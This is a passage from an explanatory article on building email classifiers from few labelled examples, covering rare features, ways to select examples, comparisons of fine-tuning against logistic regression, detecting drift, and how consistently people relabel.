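| Nimble v4-max | 8 | 28 | 19 | 19 | 136.5 |
| Jev | 3 | 17 | 23 | 43 | 101.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 99.5 |

In the second row, the program ignores an email only if its probability of being noise exceeds a threshold, which Lucca set to minimise the cost on the training emails. The threshold cut the missed emails from 12 to 7 without new labels, but it raised the noise left in the inbox from 4 emails to 33.

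The plain logistic regression has the lowest cost up to c = 6, the version with the chosen threshold from 6 to 7.5, and Gemma above 7.5. But 231 emails are too few to establish any of these rankings. At c = 10, the 95% interval for the cost difference between the logistic regression in the second row and Gemma runs from 57 in favour of the logistic regression to 81 in favour of Gemma. On a later set of 722 emails, the threshold cut the misses from 28 to 13 out of 120. Lucca had picked many of those emails because the models disagreed about them or had probably misclassified them.

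Lucca did not check whether the ignored emails had features that were missing from the training data. Some of the 12 misses may have been ordinary emails that fell just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the table shows the consequences of the mistakes but not how many came from rare features.

### New senders and private project names

A new sender is a common example of an unseen feature. Lucca's program had to identify each sender's relationship to the owner (client, supplier, family and so on). For 146 of the 231 emails, the inbox contained another labelled email from the same address, and copying the relationship from that email was right 98.6% of the time. For the other 85, the program assumed the most common relationship, which was right about 64% of the time. Gemma, which inferred the relationship from the text of a single message, was right 60% of the time across all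 231 emails. Lucca concludes that the program should ask the owner when a sender is new.

Familiar senders also explain part of the logistic regression's success. The owner had sent 16 of the 18 emails of type "other", a pattern the logistic regression could learn from the address. It scored an F1 of 0.83 on that class, while the models not trained on the inbox all scored 0.3 or lower.

Project names were a similar problem, because only the owner knew what they meant. Even with the one-line descriptions mentioned earlier, Nimble v4-max assigned 68% of the emails to the right project, while a logistic regression trained on the owner's labels got 76% of the same emails right. The descriptions didn't help every model, and adding them lowered the accuracy of the small decision model Jeva-4B from 21% to 11%.

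### More labels from the same owner

The trained model lacked general knowledge, and the language models had few or none of the owner's labels. *Train After You Measure* (Lucca, November 2026) combined general knowledge with the owner's labels by fine-tuning Tev1, an open typed decision model (continuing its training on new examples), with between 50 and 587 labels from the same inbox. Lucca compared fine-tuned versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters to a logistic regression on a fixed test set of 135 emails.

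With all 587 labels, the larger model's accuracy on message type was 77% and the logistic regression's was 73%, a difference of four or five emails. The gap in macro-F1 was much wider, 0.581 against 0.406. Before fine-tuning, the larger model had an accuracy of 53% and a macro-F1 of 0.254, so its general knowledge alone was not enough.

The 587 training emails included 7 offers and 8 spam emails. The logistic regression never found either type in the test set, no matter how many labels it was trained on. The fine-tuned models sometimes did, but rarely in both of Lucca's two runs with each number of labels. With 400 labels, for example, the larger model identified spam perfectly in one run and found none in the other.

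The test set had only one offer and two spam emails, so the wide gap in macro-F1 is based on very few examples. With all the labels, the larger model's F1 on spam was 0.67 in both runs. Macro-F1 averages the scores for six classes, so spam contributed 0.11, nearly two-thirds of the gap. The model could have scored 0.67 by finding one of the two spam emails with no false alarms, or by finding both with two false alarms.

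However, the logistic regression did better than the fine-tuned models at every number of labels on the three questions that determined what the program did with an email. With all the labels, it averaged 93%, compared with 90% for each fine-tuned model. It took under a millisecond, while the larger fine-tuned model took 1.7 seconds. Lucca recommends trying fine-tuning again only once every class has at least 15 training examples and the test set is larger. Both studies cover a single inbox, and its owner saw models' suggestions while labelling the emails, so the results may not apply to other people.

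### Scores by number of training examples

*Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (Yoon, Ruggles and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how performance depends on the number of examples. The researchers sorted paragraphs from US dam licences into 135 categories of environmental obligation, such as building a fish passage. They trained on documents from 2014 to 2016 and tested on 5,860 paragraphs from 2017. About 40 categories had no training examples.

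They compared three systems. The first was BERT, a small pretrained language model, fine-tuned to give each category its own yes-or-no output. The second was a larger language model whose prompt contained five labelled examples and the 25 category definitions most similar to the paragraph. The third used BERT to find the paragraphs that contained an obligation and the larger model to categorise them. The macro-F1 scores were:

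| Training examples per category | Categories in the test | Fine-tuned BERT | Language model with definitions | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.556 | 0.619 |
| 1–5 | 6 | 0.000 | 0.277 | 0.342 |
| 6–20 | 12 | 0.202 | 0.239 | 0.255 |
| More than 20 | 33 | 0.448 | 0.400 | 0.457 |

BERT inevitably scored zero on categories without examples, because nothing in its training taught it to predict them. Its zero on categories with one to five examples is more informative, because it had seen those in training and still never got one right. Adding the category definitions to its training texts didn't help. The larger model could use the same definitions because they were in its prompt when it classified. The most common categories were the only ones on which BERT did better than the larger model with definitions.

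The top two rows cover just eight categories, so their exact values mean little. For instance, the language model scored higher with no examples than with one to five, but this is probably due to chance.

This study and both of Lucca's measured rare classes, which are a different problem from the coupon. The prompt names a rare class and usually defines it, so a language model only has to recognise it. The coupon belongs to a common class, but nothing in the prompt indicates that it is an exception. A good score on rare classes therefore doesn't show that a model will handle such exceptions.

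### Does general knowledge make rare features harmless?

It arguably no longer matters much if the examples lack a rare feature. Ines's ten examples contained no recall notice, but the model learned about recalls from millions of other texts, so she only has to supply what is specific to her.

There is good evidence for part of this. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three doctoral students, all following the same written instructions. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and they disagreed mostly on texts that also divided the students. A good language model can apparently classify texts much as an attentive stranger would with the same instructions.

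But an attentive stranger doesn't know what Ines wants. In Lucca's October study, two people other than the owner labelled some of the emails, and they hardly agreed with the owner on which ones needed a reply. When Lucca scored the systems against their labels instead of the owner's, the logistic regression no longer ranked first on urgency or on any of the three questions about what to do with an email. Part of its lead had come from learning the owner's habits, which general knowledge can't supply.

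Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested what happens when a common word has a special meaning that the model hasn't been given, as with Ines's use of "important". They asked multiple-choice questions that depended on how an imaginary trading desk and an imaginary restaurant group used certain ordinary words. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning. The invented words were rarer, but the redefined words misled the model more because their usual meanings were plausible wrong answers. In a separate test that stated the new meaning in the prompt, the model followed it 99.8% of the time, so its difficulty was almost entirely with missing information.

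The errors are also hard to notice. When Wu and Xiao asked another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, each question ten more times, it repeated 41% of its original errors in all ten answers. On the redefined words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Asking it to explain the term first raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.8%, while giving it the real definition raised accuracy to 96.6%. Models wrote most of the questions and answer keys, and the experiment didn't measure how often people run into this problem.

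Stating a preference doesn't always correct the errors, either. In experiments by Casanova and colleagues, adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected only 35% of the mistakes models made without them, and only 21% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Some of those mistakes may have been debatable labels, which no prompt could fix, and the models were older. But current models also differ in how reliably they follow stated redefinitions. In the test where GPT-6 Astra followed them 99.8% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63% of the time.

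Models guess exceptions less reliably than other preferences. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models met requirements that had been left out of prompts for writing tasks. The models did so almost every time in 41% of cases, but in 23% when the requirement applied only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about bad weather. The preference "Promotions are unimportant unless they are for contact lenses" is also conditional. A model that meets an unstated preference may also stop doing so after an update, since updates were almost twice as likely to cause a large drop on unstated requirements as on stated ones.

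General knowledge therefore leaves fewer harmful rare features but doesn't eliminate them. In the invented inbox with 50 independent features, each in 2% of emails, ten examples left about 41 features unseen, and 56% of new emails had at least one of those. If Ines disagrees with most people on one feature in ten, and a language model handles the others correctly, only about four of the 41 can cause errors, and about 8% of new emails contain at least one of these four. The one in ten is a guess, and the true share probably varies a lot with the question. It would be low for recognising a newsletter and much higher for deciding what deserves a reply.

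## Choosing examples and writing descriptions so that less is missed

Ines can catch some of these features before she uses the classifier, because she has far more email than she has labelled. A feature found in one email in 200 has only a 5% chance of appearing in ten random examples, but it is over 99% likely to appear somewhere in 1,000 stored emails. The difficulty is finding it without reading all 1,000. There are five main ways to choose what to label:

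| How she chooses | What this tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Common kinds of email, in their true proportions | Anything rare |
| For diversity | Distinct kinds of email, even uncommon ones | Exceptions within a common kind |
| Where the classifier is unsure | Ambiguities in her criteria | Errors the classifier makes confidently |
| By keyword or similarity | Anything she can name, however rare | Anything she doesn't think of |
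| By imagining unusual cases | Cases that aren't in her stored mail | Preferences that nobody thinks to mention |

### Random and varied examples

Random sampling is the simplest way to learn how common each kind of email is, and the earlier calculations about unseen features depend on it. But it wastes labels on near-copies, such as three issues of the same newsletter.

Sampling for diversity avoids the near-copies. A program computes an embedding for each stored email, sorts the emails into ten groups with similar embeddings, and shows Ines the email closest to the centre of each group. If 5% of her mail is parcel notices, ten random examples will probably contain none, but she will see one if the program puts parcel notices in a group of their own. However, the email closest to the centre is the most typical of its group. The program would probably put the contact lens coupon among the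 promotions and show her an ordinary sale email instead.

In *Active Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification*, Ahmadnia, Yousefi Jordehi and colleagues (2025) compared such methods on five tasks, including sorting news by topic and predicting the star ratings of product reviews. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a small language model, on the chosen examples. With ten labels, the average F1 score was 56.9% for random examples and 60.7% for examples from the centres of groups. With 20 labels, it was 62.9% for random examples and 64.0% for the best of the other methods.

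Most of the gain at ten labels came from the news task, where grouping raised the score from 71.8% to 86.9%. With 20 labels, random examples did slightly better than grouping on that task. This is probably because ten random examples miss at least one of four equally common topics 22% of the time, while 20 miss one about 1% of the time. Choosing diverse examples therefore seems to help most when a random sample would miss a whole class.

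The benefit also depends on the model. With BART, another small model, grouping did worse than random sampling at ten labels (51.2% against 54.6%). When Ahmadnia and colleagues put FLAN-T5's chosen examples into the prompts of larger models, the average rose by about one point for Gemma 2 and fell by about one point for Llama 3.1. Their fine-tuning also used more than 1,000 labelled texts for validation, which someone labelling only 20 texts would not have.

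### Active learning and its blind spot

In active learning, the classifier's current predictions determine which texts the person labels next. The most common version, uncertainty sampling, picks the texts whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. This usually reduces the number of labels needed, because confirming a prediction that was already confident and correct changes the classifier little. Uncertainty sampling can't choose the first examples, since an untrained classifier has no useful predictions.

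Promptimizer, the comment filter described earlier, applies the same idea to a language model. It classifies each comment five times, shuffling the order each time, and gives priority to comments with inconsistent results. Wang and colleagues tested it with 16 people, who each began by labelling 20 comments, at least ten of them uncertain. The average F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.76 after three rounds of corrections. The automatic method they compared it with used the same starting labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether uncertain comments were a better choice than random ones.

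Uncertainty sampling can systematically pass over errors that the classifier makes confidently. Take the trained model that gave the lens coupon a 23% probability of being important:

1. The program ranks the 1,000 stored emails by how close their probabilities are to 50%. An invitation from the residents' association (52%) and a notice from the bank (47%) come near the top, and hundreds of emails may rank above the coupon.
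2. Ines labels the top few. None of them is a coupon, so the word "coupon" still has no weight.
3. Some of the emails she labels are promotions in a chatty style. She marks them unimportant, and retraining makes the weight of "unsubscribe" more negative.
4. The coupon's probability drops to 10%, say. It is now further from 50%, so the program is even less likely to select it in the next round.

Each round can therefore make the classifier more confident in its error. If lens coupons make up 1% of her mail, ten emails chosen at random would include a coupon about 10% of the time, while the ten emails the classifier is least certain about would almost never include one. Classifying each email five times has the same weakness, because a language model that follows her line about promotions will probably label a lens coupon "unimportant" every time.

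Researchers call such confident errors unknown unknowns. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains that they occur because nobody asks a person to check when a system has high confidence about whether a photo shows a cat. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the model can classify them without using whiskers or noses. It then classifies a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

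Their remedy is to search for errors among the confident predictions. The program groups items with similar features and similar confidence, and a person checks one item from each group. The program then picks more items from groups where the person found errors, while still picking some from the others. This works if errors occur in clusters. For example, a model that misclassifies one white dog will probably misclassify others. On cat and dog pictures, the method did better than checking items at random, starting with the most uncertain, or starting with those least like the training data.

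The method needs more labels than Ines wants to provide. Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed checks on 20% of the confident predictions, which could be more than 100 emails for her. With a handful of labels, she can only do the first step, which is to check one email from each of the largest groups that the classifier would archive.

### Searching for cases she can name

If Ines remembers that she uses lens coupons, she can type "coupon" into her mail program and find them in seconds, even if only one in 1,000 emails contains one. But she would miss an email that offers "20% off your next order" without using the word. A similarity search, which returns the emails whose embeddings are closest to that of an example, might find it.

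Searching lets people find examples that the labelling tool hasn't shown them. In Wang and colleagues' study of YouTube comment filters, one participant wanted to remove calls for violence but complained that "there is nowhere I can label these examples", because the tool hadn't shown any.

A search that learns from each find can stop too early. In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) tested a simple program for finding the relevant papers in four large collections. In three of them, it needed about a third of the labels to find as many relevant papers as an older tool did. In the fourth, it was faster at first but levelled off after finding fewer relevant papers than the older tool. When a search stops turning up new cases, there may still be others that look different from those already found.

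Using the classifier's own predictions to look for a rare class can also take a lot of reading. Lucca read 118 emails to find three offers and seven spam messages.

### Asking people to imagine exceptions

People can also supply cases that are in no sample. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes a game for this from *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. Players submitted websites they thought would fool a hate-speech classifier, and earned money for finding a variety of sites that it misclassified with high confidence.

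People can think of exceptions more easily when they have a definite rule. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes learning simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions, then challenging people to find exceptions to those rules. For example, a program could tell Ines that her classifier archives nearly every email that comes from a shop and has an unsubscribe link, then ask her when that would be wrong. The question might well remind her of lens coupons and product recalls. The interview by Bohra and colleagues also covers missing criteria, but each of its questions starts from a particular email.

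### Asking a language model to imagine them

A language model can list 50 unusual emails in a few seconds, but it is unclear how well such lists match the emails someone later receives. The closest evidence comes from software testing, where programmers use language models to write test cases.

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) measured how often model-written tests included the boundary values that a piece of code should handle. The tests covered about 93% of the true and false values, which are easy to infer from the code. Coverage was much lower for values that the code didn't make obvious: 35% for missing values, 39% for empty ones and 24% for negative numbers. Similarly, a model given Ines's descriptions may come up with a promotion that contains an order confirmation, but the descriptions include nothing that would lead it to contact lenses.

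An older comparison, *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), found that generated tests omitted some cases. For instance, human testers tried uploading a PDF as a cover image, but GPT-4o and LLaMA generated no such test. Some generated tests were also near-duplicates, so 50 generated emails may contain far fewer than 50 different ideas.

The expected answer for a generated case also needs checking. *EDGEGEN* (2026) creates unusual tasks for AI agents, together with the conditions for passing them, and uses a language model as the judge. When people checked ten supposedly successful runs on one benchmark, only four were correct. In the other six, the pass conditions were wrong or too loose, the judge had made a mistake, or the task lacked necessary information. Ten runs are too few for a precise error rate, but six errors are reason enough for Ines to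 label any generated emails herself.

Generated cases can reveal real weaknesses, but they don't show how often those weaknesses cause errors in real use. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studied how often five leading models recommend software packages that don't exist. All five did so more often on model-written questions than on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The paper concludes that tests on the Stack Overflow questions alone underestimate the problem, but that follows only if real users ask questions like the model-written ones. Similarly, a classifier that fails on half of 50 invented emails may have a different error rate on real emails.

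### What 15 minutes of writing achieves

The table gives the average differences, in percentage points, between the finished filters in Wang and colleagues' comparison of labelling, keyword rules and written instructions. Precision is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted to remove.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions minus labelling | +7.4 (could be chance) | +20.5 | +14.1 |
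| Instructions minus rules | −2.3 (could be chance) | +23.2 | +10.5 |
| Rules minus labelling | +9.7 | −2.7 (could be chance) | +3.6 (could be chance) |

Participants also read fewer comments when writing instructions than when labelling, 53 on average compared with 133. However, the instructions went to GPT-4, while the labels trained a much simpler model on comments chosen by uncertainty sampling. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects GPT-4's general knowledge rather than the way participants expressed their preferences.

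After five minutes, the instructed filters had higher recall than the other two kinds had at the end. Their recall rose slowly for another five minutes and then levelled off, while their precision hardly improved after the first two minutes. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comments. They seldom narrowed the existing ones, which many found harder. Ines would do the same if she kept adding kinds of unimportant email but never wrote "except coupons for contact lenses".

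Many participants who couldn't put a distinction into words pasted examples into their instructions. This sometimes failed. One participant's filter didn't remove a comment even though the instructions included that same comment as an example of what to remove. Ines should check that the classifier at least gets her own examples right.

### Finding gaps in a description with unlabelled texts

*Co-DETECT* (2025) is a tool for improving a codebook, the written instructions that researchers use for labelling texts. A codebook serves the same purpose as a set of class descriptions. The user supplies a draft and 500 to 1,000 unlabelled texts, and GPT-4.1 gives each text a label and a confidence level. When confidence is low, it also writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The tool groups similar rules, and a second model, DeepSeek-R1, condenses each group into more general rules.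 The user decides which rules to accept, edits them if necessary and runs the process again.

For Ines, a suggested rule might be that automatic notices about unpaid bills are important. Deciding on one rule can label a whole group of emails, so it may be a better use of her effort than labelling them one by one.

Revising the descriptions once improved GPT-4.1's F1 on all three test tasks. It rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech, from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions and from 0.03 to 0.33 for positive emotions. The last gain is so large because the draft description was very incomplete, and the model rarely recognised positive emotions that the draft didn't mention. The two smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much revision helps when a description has no such obvious gap.

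Ten people, five of them co-authors of the paper, also tried Co-DETECT on their own material. Nine thought it could help them discover new edge cases, but four worried that it might overlook some. Their worry is reasonable, because a text leads to a new rule only if the model reports low confidence. The experiments by Casanova and colleagues suggest that Ines's line about promotions could leave the model confident that a lens coupon is unimportant, so Co-DETECT wouldn't flag it.

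### Hand-picked examples distort estimates

Choosing texts for their usefulness makes some classes look more common than they are. Suppose Ines searches 1,000 emails for words like "appointment" and "invoice" and gets 50 hits. She labels ten of the hits, of which eight are important, and ten random emails from the remaining 950, of which two are. Half of her 20 labelled emails are important, but the best estimate for the whole inbox is much lower:

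0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%.

This correction works because she knows the size of each group and chose emails at random within it. It can't correct a sample of only the most uncertain emails, since the others had no chance of being chosen. The uncorrected share can also bias the classifier. A logistic regression trained on those 20 emails would learn too high a value for the constant b and probably classify too many emails as important.

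The mix of classes in the test data also affects how good a filter looks. Wang and colleagues selected 800 comments from more than 5,000, and an automatic tool had rated nearly half of the 800 toxic. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 test comments. The share of unwanted comments is probably much lower in an ordinary comment section. In their Promptimizer paper, Wang and colleagues cite estimates that about 6% of Reddit comments break widely shared norms and that less than 2% of Twitter posts are hate speech.

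Suppose a filter catches 80% of unwanted comments and wrongly removes 10% of the others. Its precision is 81% if 35% of comments are unwanted, but 34% if only 6% are. In the second case, about two in three removed comments are ones the person wanted to keep. Participants in the experiment therefore probably saw higher precision than they would get in daily use.

### A plan for 20 labels

Ines can now divide a budget of 20 labels among these methods. Before labelling anything, she writes her descriptions, including any exceptions she can think of, and asks a language model for a list of unusual emails that might fit neither description well. This costs no labels and gives her some ideas for searches. She then uses the labels as follows:

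| Labels | Emails | What they buy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Random emails from the past year | A rough idea of what her mail contains |
| 4 | Typical emails from groups that the first eight missed | Kinds of email she hasn't considered |
| 3 | A lens coupon, a shoe coupon and a recall notice, found by searching | Exceptions she can name |
| 2 | Emails that get different answers in repeated runs | Clearer criteria for borderline cases |
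| 3 | Emails the classifier confidently calls unimportant, from different groups | A small chance of catching a confident error |

She labels the eight random emails first, before any predictions can influence her. They come from a whole year so that seasonal mail has a chance of appearing. If three of the eight are important, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 69%. This estimate is very rough, but it avoids the bias that hand-picked examples would add.

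To choose the next four emails for her to label, a program sorts the stored emails into about a dozen groups and shows her a typical email from each of the four largest groups that have no labels yet. These groups might be parcel notices, bank messages, travel bookings and the school bulletin.

The two coupons are more informative together than alone. If Ines labelled only the lens coupon, the classifier might label all coupons important. The shoe coupon has the same layout and much of the same wording but the opposite label, which suggests that the product makes the difference. She also writes in her description that coupons for things she buys regularly are important.

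The two uncertain emails might be the invitation from the residents' association and the notice from the bank. After labelling each one, she writes down the reason as a rule that also covers similar emails.

She uses the last three labels to check emails she would otherwise never see. If one in ten of the archived emails is actually important, checking three gives her a 27% chance of finding at least one. Three correct predictions are therefore only slightly reassuring, and she will need to keep checking once the classifier is in use. If she finds an error, she should look at more emails from the same group, because there are probably more errors like it.

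This division is a judgement, and another inbox might need a different one. It gives up some general coverage, because a feature found in 5% of Ines's mail has a 64% chance of appearing in 20 random emails but only a 34% chance of appearing in eight. The four emails from unseen groups make up for part of this, but only for features that define a kind of email. Ines also shouldn't expect much higher overall accuracy than with 20 random labels, because the best selection method in the study by Ahmadnia and colleagues gained only about one point with 20 labels. The plan is worth the extra effort if a few rare emails, such as a recall notice for a child seat, matter much more to her than the rest.

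## Noticing that the texts or the person's wishes have changed

Ines's 20 labels reflect the mail she was getting and what she wanted on the day she labelled it. To separate the ways in which this can change, let x be an email and y the class Ines would give it. The probability of a particular email together with a particular class is

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x).

P(x) describes how often each kind of email arrives, and P(y|x) how likely Ines is to put such an email in class y. A classifier is an estimate of P(y|x), and it can go out of date in four ways:

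| Change | What becomes different | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x): new kinds of text arrive, but her criteria stay the same | She joins a choir and starts getting rehearsal plans, which she would always have called important |
| Label shift | P(y), the share of each class, while the emails within each class look the same | Her colleagues are away in August, so fewer emails are important |
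| Concept shift | P(y\|x): she wants a different class for the same text | Her son starts school, and the weekly bulletin becomes important |
| New class | The list of possible classes | She lets out a flat and wants a third folder for the tenants |

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, define covariate, label and concept shift in much the same way and note that they rarely occur alone. For instance, the choir also raises the share of important emails.

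Unlabelled emails depend only on P(x). If Ines changes her mind about the school bulletin and nothing else changes, her September mail looks just like her spring mail. The classifier's predictions and confidence scores also look the same, because it computes them from the emails. No test on the emails, predictions or scores can detect that she has changed her mind. Detecting it requires new labels, unless she notices it herself.

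Unlabelled emails can reveal covariate shift, but not whether the classifier handles the new emails correctly. They can also reveal label shift indirectly, because a different mix of important and unimportant emails changes P(x). A new class usually brings new texts, as when new projects began in Lucca's inbox. But if Ines decides to give the invoices she has always received their own folder, her mail stays the same, so unlabelled emails can't reveal the new class.

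### When important emails become rarer

Like a comment filter used where unwanted comments are rare, Ines's classifier loses precision when important emails become rarer, even if it treats every kind of email exactly as before. Suppose its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%, meaning that it wrongly marks 5% of the unimportant emails as important. If a share s of her mail is important, the precision is

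0.9s / (0.9s + 0.05(1 − s)).

If 36% of emails are important, as Bohra and colleagues found, the classifier marks 324 important emails and 32 unimportant ones out of every 1,000, so its precision is 91%. If only 5% are important, it marks 45 important emails and about 48 unimportant ones, and its precision falls to 49%.

| Share of mail that is important | Precision | Share of archived emails that are important |
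|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 14% |
| 36% | 91% | 6% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% |

As precision falls, an archived email is less likely to be important. A busy month is therefore riskier than a quiet one for someone who mainly fears missing an important email.

Ines can estimate the new share s of important mail from the classifier's output. If it marks a share q of her mail as important, then s = (q − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05). When it marks 9.25%, the estimate is 5%. The result is sensitive to the error rates. With a false-positive rate of 8% instead of 5%, the same 9.25% would give an estimate of only 1.5%, and ten test emails are too few to distinguish those two rates.

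If the classifier gives well-calibrated probabilities, she can also correct them. She multiplies each email's odds of being important by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old, which here is (5/95) / (36/64), or 0.094. An email's probability of being important would then fall from 60% (odds of 1.5) to 12%. For a logistic regression, this is the same as lowering the constant b by about 2.4. Both calculations assume pure label shift, and they fail if the important emails have changed in content.

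### Comparing new mail with old

To detect new kinds of text, Ines needs a reference sample, such as 200 unlabelled emails she saved when she built the classifier. A program computes embeddings for these and for 200 recent emails, then trains a small model on half of each set to tell old from new. If nothing has changed, the model can only guess on the 200 emails left out of training, and its accuracy will rarely exceed 57%. A higher accuracy means the mail has changed.

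The emails that the model most confidently classifies as recent are more useful than its accuracy, because they show what is new. Real mail always changes a little, and a seasonal greeting may be enough for the model to tell recent emails from older ones. If Ines has a long archive, she can avoid some of these seasonal differences by comparing September's emails with those from the previous September.

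Ines's labelled examples are too few to serve as the reference sample. Suppose the reference sample and the recent sample each have 200 emails, and five of the recent emails are of a kind absent from the reference sample. That is fairly good evidence of change, since all five would be recent by chance only about 3% of the time. With only ten reference emails, it would take 54 such emails among the 200 recent ones to bring that probability below 5%. In the invented inbox with 50 rare features, over half of new emails had a feature missing from the ten examples even though nothing had changed. Ines also chose many of her 20 examples because they were unusual, so some of the differences found would come from how she chose them.

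### Tracking the predictions

A simpler check is to count how many emails the classifier puts in each class every week. If it normally marks 36% as important and she gets 100 emails a week, that share will fall between about 26% and 45% in most weeks. A week at 9% would stand out, but a drop to 30% would be noticeable only after it had lasted a while.

Wang and colleagues built a chart of this kind into Puffin, the tool in which ten YouTube creators used Promptimizer's comment filters for three weeks. One creator used a filter for comments about background music to measure how the comments changed after the music changed. A change in the rate can therefore reflect a real change in the texts rather than a fault in the classifier.

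A classifier's accuracy can also stay the same while its individual answers change, particularly if it runs on a model that a company can update. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* reports a 2026 study in which two AI tools classified the same 12 mathematics tasks twice, seven weeks apart. Gemini, which Google updated between the two tests, got seven right each time, but three of its correct answers had become wrong and three of its wrong answers had become correct.

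Ines can check for this by running the classifier on her saved emails again. The texts are the same, so any changed predictions must come from the model. A few may change even without an update. Tang and Zheng report that the typed decision model Jev changed 4 of 510 labels when someone immediately repeated the same requests. At that rate, one or two changes among 200 emails would be normal, but 30 would suggest an update.

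### Labelling a few recent emails

To detect a change in her wishes, Ines has to label some recent emails, ideally choosing them at random and labeling them before she sees the predictions. Suppose the classifier's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 70%. If she labels ten emails and treats four or more errors as an alarm, she will notice the drop only 35% of the time. With 30 emails and an alarm at seven errors, she will notice it 84% of the time. In both cases, the risk of a false alarm is below 3%.

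She can also relabel some of her old emails and compare the new labels with the originals. But she will find differences even if her wishes haven't changed, because people often label the same email differently the second time.

### How consistently people repeat their own labels

In an experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between two chatbot answers to questions they had asked in real life. Three days later, they chose again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones.

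Studies of text labelling have found somewhat higher agreement. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. They repeated 74% of their labels overall, and the averages for the four tasks ranged from 69% to 81%. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, which probably lowered these figures. But *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), a study of hate speech that did not select texts this way, also found about 74%. Its 22 participants waited between two and eight weeks before labelling again, and those who waited longer were not clearly less consistent.

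Experts also label the same material differently when they return to it. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, describes nine machine learning experts who labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave 82% of the pages the same label both times. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, doing this three times over several months. The expert had invented the labels, but agreement between the rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

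The consistency of repeated labels also depends on the task. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale, every repeated rating was within one point of the original. With only two classes, a one-point difference could still flip a label.

This inconsistency limits how accurate any classifier can appear. Suppose Ines repeats 82% of her labels, like the experts. A classifier that always gave each email the label she would choose most often would match between 82% and 90% of a new set of her labels. It would match 90% if she were equally inconsistent on every email, and 82% if all the inconsistency came from emails where she was equally likely to choose either label.

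### Telling a change of mind from inconsistency

If Ines relabels 20 old emails, she should expect about four labels to differ even if her criteria are the same. A change of mind is easier to recognise from the direction of the differences than from their number. If her criteria haven't changed, the old and new labels are interchangeable, so an email is as likely to switch from unimportant to important as the other way round. If six emails switch, they would all switch in the same direction by chance only 3% of the time. In the experiment Amershi describes, a test of this kind found significant changes for six of the nine experts.

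She should also check what the switched emails have in common, because two changes of mind in opposite directions could cancel out. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, uses a similar rule to infer people's preferences from their online histories. It treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as possible evidence of a real change.

A person's criteria can change even while they are labelling. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution and presents a tool that lets people sort the texts within each class into named groups, which they can later move as a whole. People who used the tool revised more of their labels and labelled more consistently. If Ines kept all her coupons in one group, she could reconsider them together instead of finding each one.

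Life events are also a good reason to check. In a study for *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people named six of their preferences that a planned new experience might affect. They rated these on a seven-point scale before the experience and again about two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 experiences that took place and had complete ratings, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points. Some of those changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, but a new job or a child's first term at school is still a sensible time to relabel a few emails.

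### How fast classifiers go out of date

How long a classifier stays accurate depends greatly on what it predicts. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks, while a version retrained every three months was much more stable. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which suggests that some of the patterns the classifier had learned had reversed. New vocabulary alone would more likely have lowered the score to about 0.5.

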